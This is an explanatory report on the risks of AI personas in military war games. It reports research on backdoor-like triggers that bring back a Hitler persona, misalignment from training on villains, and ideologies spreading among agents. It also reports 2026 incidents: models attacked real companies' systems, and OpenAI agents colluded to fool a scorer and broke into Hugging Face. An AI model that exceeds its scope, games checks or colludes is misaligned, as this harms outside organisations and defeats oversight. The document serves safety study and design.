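The most worrying failure for war games came from a role-play instruction. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 answers that matched facts about Adolf Hitler's life, such as a liking for Wagner. All 90 questions asked for answers in an unusual format. Without inoculation, models asked for their name in that format claimed to be Hitler 31 percent of the time.

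The researchers then repeated the training with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". This worked in nine of ten attempts, and most of the resulting models claimed to be Hitler nearly every time they were given the instruction, but rarely or never without it. The instruction "When roleplaying, be funny!" led some models to claim to be Hitler in up to 90 percent of answers, while others never did. Even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" could trigger the claim. All of these tests used the unusual format, and without it the models behaved normally.

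A different instruction, about answering as a well-known person of the twentieth century might, was much safer, because the Hitler persona then returned only when the wording was very close to the original. There is no obvious way to predict which instructions will be safer.

The triggers need not mention role-play. Dubiński and colleagues also inoculated models against insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" instruction. Those models gave misaligned answers when told to be honest or truth-seeking, but a model without this training did not. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) offers a partial explanation. The prompts that brought back the most bad behaviour put the model into an internal state similar to the one the inoculation had produced. This similarity predicted the result better than comparing the prompts' text did, so a person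 reading two prompts may not see which is dangerous.

Inoculation can still be well worth using. Anthropic's researchers, whose results Dubiński and colleagues summarise, found that it reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90 percent, and the company has begun using it to train Claude. Anthropic's conditions were more favourable because the model learned from its own answers and its training included its reasoning. Dubiński and colleagues tested these two differences separately.

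Training GPT-4.1 on its own answers cut its misalignment under the original instruction from 21.6 to 11.6 percent. The same method also helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B. Training DeepSeek on another model's answers and the reasoning behind them gave a misalignment rate of 3.1 percent, compared with 18.4 percent in an otherwise similar test without the reasoning. In a war game, a private note explaining why Torvia is lying might have the same effect as the reasoning.

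### Training on villains

None of these experiments used war-game transcripts. The closest are studies that trained models to play characters.

In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had a model answer ordinary questions about health, careers and car maintenance as an "Evil" character, then trained two smaller models on the answers. Both became much more misaligned than models trained on wrong advice, which were hardly misaligned. The result for wrong advice differs from OpenAI's with GPT-4o, so its effect evidently depends on the model or the test. The "Evil" models did about as well as before on a broad test of knowledge, so testing general competence would not have revealed the change.

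Su and colleagues also trained a flattering character and one that confidently made things up. Those two traits carried over to new subjects more strongly than evil did. The invented facts in Red's transcripts, such as the false treaty citation in NSI's game, may therefore be a greater risk to a staff office than the malicious content.

They also tried a trigger, training the model on 500 hostile examples that began with a short phrase such as "persona: evil" and 500 harmless ones without it. The character appeared strongly when the phrase was present and stayed near its normal level otherwise. This is encouraging for a designer who wants Torvia to appear only when a password is given, though they tested only the exact phrase and not similar ones.

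Villains also affect a model's other behaviour when they are only part of a larger cast. In *The Rise of Darkness*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B on dialogue from a collection of 95 characters, 21 of them villains. As they raised the villains' share of the training data from zero to half, the model got steadily better at role-play and steadily worse on tests of offensiveness and bias. An officer school that wants a better Red would notice the improved role-play at once, but would need a separate safety test to detect the offensiveness and bias.

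Training a model to play a character may make it less safe even if the character is not a villain. *Beware of Your Po!* (2025) reports on 95 models, each trained to play one character. Their average score on a test of harmful requests fell from 98.46 to 74.78, with large differences between characters. A model with a lower score is more likely to help someone who asks for something dangerous. This differs from emergent misalignment, in which a model may harm someone who made no such request.

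### A shared model in a defence ministry

Suppose Aldmark's defence ministry runs one model for all its offices. Its war gamers fine-tune the model on 6,000 of Torvia's turns from past games, full of threats, false promises and attacks on shipping. A month later, a staff officer who has never played the game asks the same model to assess a neighbour's offer to limit naval patrols.

The first step in the danger is certain, because the officer gets answers from weights that the Torvia training has changed.

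There is also good evidence that training on hostile characters can make a model less safe in general, although the studies that used characters involved fairly small models. We can only infer whether Torvia's transcripts would have this effect. They might be less harmful than the laboratory sets because they concern states rather than users, the human players know that Torvia may lie, and the operational prompt gives the reason for the lying. But in many turns the model deceives the person it is talking to, much as the assistant in the insecure code examples deceived its users.

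The guess about where the harm would appear is better grounded. The fishing-trip result and the work of Li and colleagues both suggest that requests resembling the game carry the most risk. A question about annual leave would probably get a normal answer, but a question about naval patrols in a disputed strait closely resembles one of Torvia's turns. A bad answer to that question would also do the ministry the most harm.

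Any description of how a bad answer would look in a ministry is mostly speculation. The experiments counted blatant misbehaviour, such as recommending crimes, and did not test for subtler errors. An assessment that subtly overstated a neighbouring country's good faith would do more damage in a ministry because nobody would notice the error.

The ministry could test for some of this by giving the model real staff tasks before and after the training, including tasks about ships, treaties and exercises. If one answer in 200 were bad, it would need about 600 answers for a 95 percent chance of seeing one. It might get an earlier warning if it could inspect the model's activations. Wang and colleagues saw the toxic persona feature grow more active when only 5 percent of the training data was bad, before the model's answers to their test questions showed any misalignment.

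Some military developers want to remove a model's refusals, and doing so before training it on hostile material could make any resulting misalignment worse. Wang and colleagues found that models without safety training became about as misaligned as safety-trained models after ordinary fine-tuning, but substantially more misaligned after reinforcement learning. A designer who used reinforcement learning to reward Torvia for deceiving Blue would be closer to the second case.

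The simplest precaution is to use the fine-tuned model only for war games. The war gamers could train a separate copy, or use a common form of fine-tuning that stores the changes in a small file and leaves the original weights unchanged. They would load the file for a game and remove it afterwards. The staff officer would then get the ordinary model, provided the ministry controls who can load the Torvia file and where.

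## How a hostile role can persist without any training

A ministry can avoid the effects of changed weights by keeping the model it fine-tuned to play Torvia away from the staff office. This does not protect a planner who plays against an ordinary model with a hostile prompt and then asks it a serious question in the same chat.

The hostile prompt and every earlier turn of the game are still in the model's context window, so a threat from turn two is part of the input when the model answers in turn seven. Saved notes can carry that text into later conversations, and an AI agent that can open files may come across an old transcript in a shared folder.

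Suppose a planner plays six turns against an AI acting as the Russian president, in a crisis game like the one NSI ran. In turn three, the president claims that a treaty gives Russia a safety zone around its platform. In turn five, he mentions standing orders for the Northern Fleet to sink any ship that tries to board. The model has invented both. The planner then writes, "The game is over. Give me a neutral assessment of how Russia would respond if Norway inspected a platform like this."

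The president's character and his false claims could both carry over into the answer. The evidence suggests that the claims are more persistent, but it comes from separate experiments on different models.

### Removing the prompt but keeping the conversation

The planner might try deleting the operational prompt and continuing the conversation. A software fault led to a test of something similar. In February 2026, a personal agent called Paul, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5, answered a greeting by referring to Paul as someone else. In *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, Fraile Navarro (2026) traced this to software that supplied Paul's persona only on the first turn of a session. On later turns, the model received the whole conversation without it.

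When the software supplied the persona every time, the model stayed in character in all 46 tests. When it didn't, the result depended on what had just happened in the conversation. After one automated status check, all ten sessions went wrong in some way, and in eight of them the model treated Paul as another person. After a conversation with a human that included many details about Paul, the model kept the role in all 20 sessions.

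Six turns of argument with a planner are much more like that human conversation than like a status check, so the model could easily keep playing the Russian president after the prompt is deleted. But Paul was a friendly assistant, and Fraile Navarro tested only one model.

A normal tone is also poor evidence of which character is answering. Some agents that had lost the role resumed chatting normally after the user corrected them. But when asked whom the user was talking to, only 1 of 18 answered as Paul, compared with all 17 agents that had the persona throughout.

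A role that is defined only by the transcript may not last. In the simulated stories of *ANIMASK* (2026), models without a persona description first inferred their character from earlier scenes, then drifted away from it as the story got longer.

Even a persona whose prompt stays in place can fade. Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, had seven models play eight fictional characters, some of them villains, for more than 100 rounds. At first, the models complied with more unsafe requests in character than they did without a persona. They refused more as the dialogue went on and ended up close to their normal behaviour. The characters faded most when users asked for everyday help, such as recipes and travel plans. This is reassuring about long office sessions, but the planner asks a question straight after turn six, when the persona may not have faded yet.

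### The assistant axis

Researchers can also look inside a model to see how far it has moved from its usual character. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, a project partly run through Anthropic's fellowship programme, had three open models play 275 roles, from consultant to demon. They recorded the models' activations and calculated a direction in much the same way as a persona vector:

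> assistant axis = average activations as the usual assistant − average activations in the other roles

A high value on this axis means the model is behaving like the assistant its developers trained, and a low value means it is closer to some other character.

Other AI models then played users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The models stayed near their usual character when helping with coding and writing, but moved steadily away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. They moved most when users pressed them to reflect on their own nature, confided distress, or asked them to write in a particular voice. Asking a model to play a foreign president is a request to write in a particular voice.

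The wording of the latest message predicted a model's position on the axis well, which suggests that the current request matters more than the model's position a turn earlier. Bounded, analytical tasks, such as a neutral assessment, tend to bring a model back to its normal range. In one case, Qwen 3 32B, playing a criminal information broker, returned to that range after several requests for ordinary explanations and refused the next harmful question about half the time.

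An earlier role can affect a model's next answer. Lu and colleagues gave models a role and an unrelated question in the first turn, then asked a harmful question in the second, such as how to run a ransomware attack. The further the first answer was from the usual assistant persona, the more often the second was harmful, with a moderate correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. The character also mattered, since a demon role led to more harmful answers than an angel role even though both were about equally far from the assistant. Because the second question was always harmful, the test does not show whether a hostile role distorts a neutral assessment.

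The researchers limited the movement with activation capping, which sets a minimum value for the model's activations along the axis. If the minimum is 2, the program raises a value of 0.5 to 2 and leaves a value of 3 unchanged. Capping cut harmful answers to role-play jailbreaks by nearly 60 percent without lowering scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics and other skills.

A war gamer would want capping only after the last turn, because it also makes the model worse at playing villains. With capping on, Qwen still accepted the part of the information broker but suggested ethical alternatives or refused. Capping requires access to the model's activations, which a ministry has if it runs an open model itself but not if it uses ChatGPT. With that access, the ministry could also monitor the model for drift, as Anthropic suggests, and check the reading before anyone asks for a serious assessment.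 None of the three models tested was among the most capable available, so the results may not hold for more capable ones.

### Bad examples in the prompt

Emergent misalignment can also occur without fine-tuning. Afonin and colleagues reported in 2025 that a few harmful examples in a prompt can lead a model to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) investigates which features of the prompt cause this.

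In one experiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro received eight pieces of bad advice about either money or extreme sports, followed by one of 64 questions, most of them on other subjects. Some prompts presented the advice as documents to consult, and others as a series of questions and answers for the model to continue. Fewer than 1 percent of the model's answers were misaligned when the advice was in documents. The rate was higher in the question-and-answer format, by 30 percentage points for the financial advice and 31.6 points for the sports advice.

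The planner's session is closer to another of their tests, in which the bad advice appeared as the model's own earlier replies. This history alone led to misaligned answers at most 4.8 percent of the time. When the researchers also told the model to keep the same style, attitude and way of deciding, the rate rose by about 45 percentage points for Gemini. For Grok 4.1, it reached 35.2 percent with financial advice and 19 percent with sports advice.

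The planner's wording when asking for the assessment could therefore matter a good deal. "Build on your earlier analysis and keep the same format" might come close to asking the model to continue as before, whereas "Give me a neutral assessment" does not ask for that.

The model matters at least as much. Liu and colleagues found no such effect in GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or Qwen3.5. Red's lies also differ from the bad advice because Red tells them to an opponent in a game rather than to someone asking for help.

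Labeling the bad advice as untrusted can help with susceptible models. In tests where models were asked to continue the advice, 40 to 56 percent of answers were misaligned. When a system message described the advice as untrusted evidence, the same tests produced no misaligned answers out of 105. War-game software could add a similar message about Red's turns when the game ends.

### Telling the model to forget

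False claims may be harder to neutralise than bad behaviour. In *Reset Is Not Recovery*, Shnaidman (2026) had a user repeatedly insist on a wrong answer to a factual question and then withdraw it. Shnaidman tested whether the model went back to answering as if the user had never mentioned the wrong answer. Seven small open models each answered two sets of questions, giving 14 cases.

| What happened after the false claim | Cases with a full recovery |
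|---|---|
| The user took it back, a system message told the model to disregard it, or the model checked its own answer | 2 or 3 of 14 for each method |
| A neutral summary replaced the conversation | 11 of 14 |
| The program rebuilt the facts of the task from scratch | 12 of 14 |
| The program deleted the conversation containing the claim | 14 of 14 |

The perfect score for deletion is unsurprising, because the model then receives almost the same text as a model that was never given the claim. The poor results for the other instructions are more informative, because "The game is over" also leaves the false claims in the conversation.

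Giving the models reliable evidence raised accuracy from 36.8 to 92.9 percent, even with the conversation intact. A planner who has to stay in the same session should therefore paste in the treaty text as well as asking for neutrality. The false claims in Shnaidman's study came from an insistent user, not from a character the model was playing. The largest model had only 14 billion parameters, so a current commercial model may recover more easily.

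### Memory, shared files and other agents

Starting a new session removes the conversation, but a memory feature can bring parts of it back. For example, the software might save the note "Northern Fleet has standing orders to sink boarding vessels". In the original session, the model could see that a character in a game had made this claim, but the note leaves out that context and reads as a fact about Russia.

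An AI system's guesses can become stored facts. Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin (2026) studied assistants that remembered personal details about their users in *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*. The assistants mentioned their guesses in later conversations, and the guesses entered the record when users confirmed them or let them pass. Wrong entries that nobody corrected became entrenched. A false claim about the Northern Fleet could become entrenched in the same way if planners kept seeing it in their assistant's answers.

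Better filters reduce the problem without removing it. *What to Admit and How to Present* (Liu and Ding, 2026) compared the usual practice of inserting saved notes word for word with two filters that control which notes the model sees and how they are presented. With the filters, failures such as flattery and the use of notes on unrelated subjects fell by 6.7 and 8.8 percentage points. For a war game, the simplest filter would be to save nothing from Red's turns. If officers need a record, each note should state that a fictional character made the claim during an exercise.

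Files can carry goals as well as claims. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents that received harmful goals in their instructions and stored them for a later agent to pursue, even when that agent used a different model. Some agents used shared files instead when researchers turned the memory feature off.

In *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026), AI agents working on a programming project spread ideologies to one another, including the supremacy of a particular country. The ideologies spread through messages and memory files that remain after the conversation is wiped. The researchers had refined these ideologies to spread, which a war gamer would have no reason to do with Torvia. Even so, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted the one harmful ideology that the researchers tested on a range of models, and a short warning in the agents'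 instructions almost stopped the spread.

An AI adviser on Blue's side could also change just by playing against Red. In *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits*, Chang, Luss and colleagues (2026) gave models yes-or-no personality questions before and after five-round games about cooperation and betrayal. The table shows the change in how often an ordinary player gave the Machiavellian answer.

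| Model | After playing two other ordinary players | After playing one malicious and one benevolent player |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | +14 points | +25 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +6 points (could be chance) | +36 points |
| Qwen2.5 72B | −9 points | −8 points |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0 points | +1 point (could be chance) |

Repeating the ordinary player's instructions on every turn made the first two models worse, possibly in part because the instructions described the model as "a competitive game player". Adding statements that the model had agreed with before the game, such as one about treating people kindly, removed most of the change. Questionnaire answers don't show how a model would advise a commander, but this result is a reason to close the adviser's session after the game as well as Red's.

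Old files are also worth clearing promptly. *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (2026) found that removing an established belief from a group of agents is harder than preventing it.

### What the planner would probably get

| Session | What the model receives with the question | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Same session | The president's prompt and all six turns | A calm assessment that repeats the president's inventions |
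| New session, memory off | Only the question | The model's ordinary mistakes |
| New session, memory on | The question and any saved notes | Inventions that no longer have any visible link to the game |

In the same session, a current model seems fairly unlikely to give an openly menacing answer, because the planner has asked for neutral analysis and has not asked it to continue the role. But the model could easily repeat the false claim about standing orders, and a measured tone would make that claim more believable. The new session without memory is clearly the best choice. A new session with memory is hard to rank against the same session, because the result depends on what, if anything, the software's saved notes say about the game.

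None of these experiments had a model play a real country's leader and then assess that country, so these predictions combine results from rather different situations. A direct test would take little effort. The designers could write six turns in which the president makes five false claims, ask for the assessment 100 times in each kind of session, and count how many of the claims appear. Repeating the test with a mild president who makes the same five claims would show whether the hostility itself has any effect.

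### What the planner remembers

A new session clears the model's context, but the planner still remembers the game. A week later, the planner may remember reading that the Northern Fleet has orders to sink boarding vessels but forget that the claim came from a chatbot playing a president. If the claim goes into a staff paper, it will look like any other statement about Russia.

The planner can also bring the claim back in a new session by asking, "Given the Northern Fleet's standing orders, how should Norway approach the platform?" The model then receives the invented claim from a user who treats it as true. Shnaidman's models gave much more weight to a wrong answer when a user insisted on it.

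Earlier games give some reason to think players accept what an AI tells them. NSI's attachés argued over a legal framework that the AI playing Russia had made up, and only one player in the CIA's April game asked an assistant for its sources. But both examples are of behaviour during play, and the organisers' questions afterwards do not show what the players believed about real countries a month later.

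A war game is meant to produce some carry-over. An officer who leaves NSI's game expecting Russia to exploit disagreements among the allies has learned something the Russia specialists would endorse. But the same officer may also leave with a false belief about treaty law. After the game, the game master could hand out a list of Red's factual claims, each marked true, false or unverified. A person, not the model, should check the list.

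An officer school could find out how much this matters by testing students' knowledge of the real country before the game, just after it and a month later. A comparison group would read the same false claims in a written scenario. If the players later believed more of the claims than the readers did, arguing with an AI enemy would be a worse source of false beliefs than reading the scenario.

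## Test attackers that reached real systems in 2026

In 2026, AI models that developers had told to attack practice targets broke into the systems of real companies. This happened in cyber evaluations, which measure how well a model can attack computer systems, not in military war games. The models had attack tasks but not necessarily hostile characters. The cases are relevant to war games because actions meant for an exercise had effects outside it. The break-ins caused harm immediately, while an invented order to the Northern Fleet has no effect until a planner believes it.

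### What Anthropic found

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), each model was attempting a capture-the-flag challenge, in which a model receives a fictional scenario and has to break into another machine on the network to retrieve a hidden piece of data (the flag). In one scenario Claude played an employee attacking a made-up company from within, so at least one test included a simple hostile persona.

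Irregular, a Tel Aviv company that tests models for AI developers, provided the practice environment. Anthropic told the model in its prompt that this was a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left internet access on. The prompt also set no limits on where the model could look for the flag.

Claude Opus 4.7 did the most serious damage. The name of its fictional target matched a real company's web address. In four runs, the model had trouble reaching the practice target, found the real company online and attacked that instead. It took login details and got into a database containing several hundred rows of live company data. In every run, it eventually concluded in its written reasoning that the system was real, but concluding this never led it to stop. Twice it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

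Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public registry while trying to break into a fictional company. The software was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used login details from it to reach more of that company's systems. Early in the run, the model had written that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then concluded that it was still in a simulation, partly because the computers' date was in 2026. Anthropic accepts that the model went too far, regardless of whether it thought the systems were real.

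An internal research model also failed to reach its fictional target. It scanned about 9,000 other targets and broke into one company's application, but later stopped when it worked out that the machine had nothing to do with the challenge.

This was the newest of the three models, but Anthropic warns against drawing conclusions from a few uncontrolled cases. The warning is sound because each model had a different scenario and came across different clues.

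Anthropic found the break-ins in six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed, or about one in 23,500. It does not say how many of the reviewed runs had internet access, so this rate does not show how often a model with internet access attacks a real company. Neither of the two organisations Anthropic had managed to contact had noticed the intrusion.

Anthropic stopped its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it began the review. It promised wider monitoring of test transcripts and stricter checks on outside testers. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated summary, also lists organisational changes and a temporary halt in training. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Anthropic has since disclosed a fourth incident.

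The three models had safety training but ran without the filters and monitoring that Anthropic adds to its public versions, which the company says would have blocked the attacks. A war gamer who gets a supplier to switch off similar filters in the hope of a more convincing Red would be relying on the boundary alone.

### The same fault at Meta and Google

On 5 August, Meta disclosed a break-in by its model Muse Spark 1.1. In a statement quoted by Griffin and Metz in *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing*, the company said a mistake by Irregular had given the model internet access. The model then exploited a weakness in an outside service.

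Meta's statement did not describe the task or say whether the model mistook the service for part of the test. Hindustan Times' *Meta's AI model ‘hacked’ another company's systems during testing* reports that Irregular called the fault the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed, so the exercise may have been similar. The harm is also unclear. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, which broke the story, cites an unnamed source who said the model had changed the company's internal systems. Meta would not give NPR (2026) more details. Meta promised a full retrospective, and Irregular said it was writing a white paper on running such tests safely.

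Google's case happened in May, but the company confirmed it only in September. Rediff's *Google Gemini hacked three companies in first known AI 'breakout'* (2026) reports that Irregular had asked Gemini to retrieve data from a fictional company that shared its name with a real one. The test again had open internet access, and Gemini entered three companies' systems using login details it had guessed or found online.

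In a statement carried by Reuters' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known autonomous breakout by Google's AI* (2026), Google said the model thought the sites were within the scope of its test. Google also said the model stopped in all three cases. Kerns (2026) reports in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* that it took no information. Google made sure the three companies knew, and Irregular changed its testing processes.

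Google had not thought the matter worth announcing, because the model did no damage and withdrew when it discovered the mistake. Google compared the episode to a bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders to find weaknesses in its systems. The comparison is poor, because a company that runs a bug bounty invites people to look, and nothing suggests that these three had invited Gemini. The claim that the model stopped as soon as it recognised a real company rests on Google's word. Google has not named the victims or the version of Gemini.

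### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI also disclosed that its models had hacked an institution's website through a misconfigured test. An unnamed source linked the incident to Irregular. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, was a different kind of event.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what happened from the agents' messages and written reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a benchmark called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into target software through a specified weakness and retrieve a flag. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible.

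The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found one another through a shared store of software and used it as a message board. Within hours, they had worked out how to generate the flags without doing the tasks. They expected the scorer to check the record of each run and reject any flag obtained improperly, so they looked for ways to fool it. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, which Wijk and colleagues judged to be mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never set up the check that the agents were trying to evade.

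The agents' reasoning shows that they recognised the attack was outside their task. They joined because they expected the research to help everyone on the board and because they tended to help their "peers". More than 90 percent of the 533 agents already established on the board quickly took part. They became able to run their own code on Hugging Face's servers and moved further into its systems until the company locked them out on 13 July.

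The investigators had six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI tools they call "often-unreliable" to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but the finding about motive seems solid because work on fooling the scorer dominated the board before the attack began.

### Three causes

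These cases involved different combinations of three failures: the boundary around the exercise was faulty, the model treated a real target as simulated in its written reasoning and subsequent actions, or the model pursued its task beyond the permitted scope.

| Model | Boundary | Took the target for part of the exercise? | Continued after recognising a real system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Internet left open | At first, and in two runs even after recognising it as real | Yes |
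| Claude Mythos 5 | Internet left open | Yes, after some doubt | Did not settle on that conclusion |
| Anthropic's research model | Internet left open | For most of the run | No |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | Internet left open | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Gemini | Internet left open | Yes, according to Google | No, according to Google |
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | Agents broke out | No | Yes |

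A faulty boundary is the easiest cause to fix. The organisers can close the connection, then check that it is closed by trying to reach the internet from the model's machine before the exercise starts. Anthropic concedes that such checks, and live monitoring, could have prevented its incidents.

The mistaken belief came partly from the prompt. Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access, so Claude could explain away every sign that a system was real. Anthropic thinks Claude would probably not have gone online if the prompt had listed which systems were in scope. Telling a model in a war-game prompt that "this is only an exercise" could lead to the same mistake if nobody has checked that it is true.

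Clearer instructions do much less to stop a model that knowingly exceeds its scope. OpenAI's agents already knew that Hugging Face was off limits, so repeating this in the prompt would have told them nothing new. Stopping them required barriers that did not depend on their cooperation and human monitors who could end the runs. Opus 4.7 is harder to classify because it continued its attack on a real company, but its prompt had set no limits.

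Anthropic describes its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. That fairly describes how Claude reached the internet, but it is less accurate for the four runs in which Opus 4.7 recognised a real system and kept going. Blaming the set-up also doesn't excuse the developers. In a letter, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) calls misconfigurations by testing partners "unacceptable when the stakes are this high" and asks for federal standards on testing, containment and disclosure.

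No one has established that emergent misalignment caused any of these attacks. Anthropic saw no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own, and METR's investigation did not cover how OpenAI's agents acquired their habits in training.

### An enemy with tools

Suppose Torvia's designers build the network of Aldmark's main port on a practice server, then give Torvia a computer and ask it to disable that network. Torvia would have much the same task as the models in these tests. A calmer temperament would not make it safer, because the models that broke into real companies were trying to reach a goal, and most had no known hostile character.

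Several of the attacks began when the exercise blocked the model. Opus 4.7 and the research model could not reach their practice targets, and the OpenAI agents that started looking for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks. A model in a war game will face the same problem whenever Blue defends itself well. Torvia's instructions should therefore allow it to report that the attack did not work, and the game should treat this as a legitimate result.

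Names are another hazard, because a fictional target can share its name with a real business, as happened with both Opus 4.7 and Gemini. Designers can check that no real port is called Aldmark, but a game like NSI's uses real countries on purpose. If an AI playing Russia had internet access and was ordered to disrupt the Norwegian coast guard, a search would lead it to the real one.

War game designers should also be cautious about safety figures for ordinary products. OpenAI said that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold with ChatGPT's usual software and system prompt, according to Defense One (2026). A war game replaces that prompt with an order to attack, so it may lose much of the protection.

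A persona that only writes text does not carry this risk. If Torvia writes "Our hackers shut down the port", the sentence goes only to the game master. The model may be just as hostile, confused about what is real and ready to break the rules, but it cannot access a server. Its words can do harm outside the game only if a person believes them or acts on them.

Whether a persona is text-only depends on what is attached to the model, not on how Torvia communicates. If software automatically runs Torvia's code or posts its press statements online, Torvia has tools. Web search also needs care, because Gemini's searches led it to some of the login details it used. A fixed folder of documents gives Torvia most of the same knowledge without access to outside systems.

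### Has a military persona leaked?

None of these disclosures describes persona leakage from a military war game, and neither do the published accounts of NSI's game or the Snow Globe trials. Cyber evaluations have shown that an attacker with tools can reach a real victim. A military persona might do the same, but there is no public example of it.

The lack of an example is weak evidence that it has never happened. Anthropic's incidents went back to April, but it found them only when it searched its records in July, after OpenAI's disclosure. Google knew about its case by late July but didn't disclose it publicly until The Wall Street Journal asked. A defence ministry that ran its games on a classified network would have even less reason to disclose a leak, and outsiders would be unlikely to find one.

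## A proposal to require a safety case before such games inform policy

A persona that only writes text can still do harm if a ministry changes its plans because of that text. Matlin and Riedl argue in *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts* (2026) that no war game using language models should inform planning, doctrine, policy or crisis response without an auditable safety case. They and eight colleagues reviewed the field in *Shall We Play a Game? Language Models for Open-ended Wargames* (2025).

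Some developers propose the uses that Matlin and Riedl want to restrict. Brennan and colleagues, who tested Snow Globe with human players, recommend open-ended games for planning and decision support as well as training.

### What a safety case contains

Safety-critical industries have used safety cases for decades. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) defines a safety case as an argument that others can assess, showing how risks have been reduced to an appropriate level.

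A safety case consists of a claim, an argument and evidence. Suppose the claim is that Torvia, the persona the model plays, cannot damage any computer outside the game. The argument is that the model only produces text, which goes only to the game master. The evidence might be the record of a test in which an engineer tried to reach the internet from the model's machine and failed. An auditor can challenge any of this. For example, the test may be out of date, or the argument may leave out a program that posts Torvia's press statements online.

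This is an argument from inability, meaning a claim that the model can't do the harm. In an argument from control, the ministry grants that the model could do harm and shows that other measures would stop it. No ministry can argue that Torvia is unable to mislead Aldmark's officers, since its role is to mislead them. For that risk the ministry has to argue from control, which mostly concerns what people do with Torvia's words after the game.

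Matlin and Riedl do not accept ordinary benchmark scores as a substitute. A benchmark usually asks fixed questions, whereas an open-ended game can take any course. A model's answers may also be unstable. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* cites research in which rewording a question changed a model's answer, and its designers repeated their runs and shuffled the answer options for this reason. Even a steady score on such a test does not show what Torvia will do in the sixth turn of an unscripted game.

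### Five ways a game can mislead

Matlin and Riedl attribute the danger to the fact that the model's text can decide both what a player attempts and what then happens in the game. They name five failure modes, and the example of Torvia makes them easy to picture.

Decision laundering, on a plain reading, means presenting a choice that people have already made, or have left to a model, as the finding of a game. Suppose an Aldmark admiral wants more minesweepers. The staff run eight games with an AI playing Torvia, and in one of them Torvia mines the strait. Ministers read in their briefing that AI war gaming "identified a mine threat". They never hear about the other seven games, and no officer has to defend the purchase.

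Adjudication opacity means that nobody can find out why a move succeeded. Torvia's mines close the strait for three weeks because the model acting as referee wrote that they did. Its ruling may or may not have accounted for Aldmark's minesweepers. The admiral's staff then plan for a three-week closure without any source for that figure.

Role collapse is most obvious when a persona stops playing its part. Torvia might start proposing joint patrols as a helpful assistant would, much as some of Snow Globe's characters drifted towards negotiation. A model that plays both Torvia and the referee could also confuse the two roles and rule in favour of the plan it has just written.

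In escalation through adjudication, the referee's ruling makes a crisis worse without either player choosing it. For example, Torvia orders a patrol boat to follow an Aldmark tanker, but the referee's narrative has the boat ram and sink the tanker. Aldmark then retaliates for an attack that Torvia never ordered. Anyone who later counts how often the persona goes to war will include this game, unless the log records orders separately from outcomes.

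A failure of strategic imagination is harder to notice because nothing goes visibly wrong. Torvia attacks with ships, missiles and propaganda in every game, and Aldmark's plan holds. A real government might instead buy the company that insures ships in the strait and cancel their cover. Aldmark would gain unjustified confidence in its plan because the games never tested it against such a move. Cohen has a similar worry, doubting that models can capture how odd people are.

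### Checking the model that judges the moves

War gamers have worked on adjudication for two centuries, so this part of a safety case has the most practical guidance. In an October 2026 preprint, Epstein measured how often AI referees contradict themselves and tested four methods of setting the number that a 20-sided die must reach.

| Method | Who sets the target |
|---|---|
| Rigid | A fixed rule, using the odds that the player claims |
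| Semi-rigid | A model adjusts the rule's result and gives its reason |
| Free | A model sets the target itself |
| Panel | Four models each give a number, and the median counts |

In one case, a player claimed a 60 percent chance of success and rolled a 10. The fixed rule set the target at (100 − 60)/5 + 1 = 9 and added 2 to the roll, so the action succeeded by 12 to 9. Gemini 3.1 Pro, ruling freely, set the target at 12 and added nothing to the roll, so the same action failed.

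Checking how often Red wins would not reveal this problem. The panel changed 40 of the 378 outcomes compared with the fixed rule, but successes rose only from 271 to 279 because most of the changes cancelled out. Torvia's overall success rate could look normal while different attacks succeeded.

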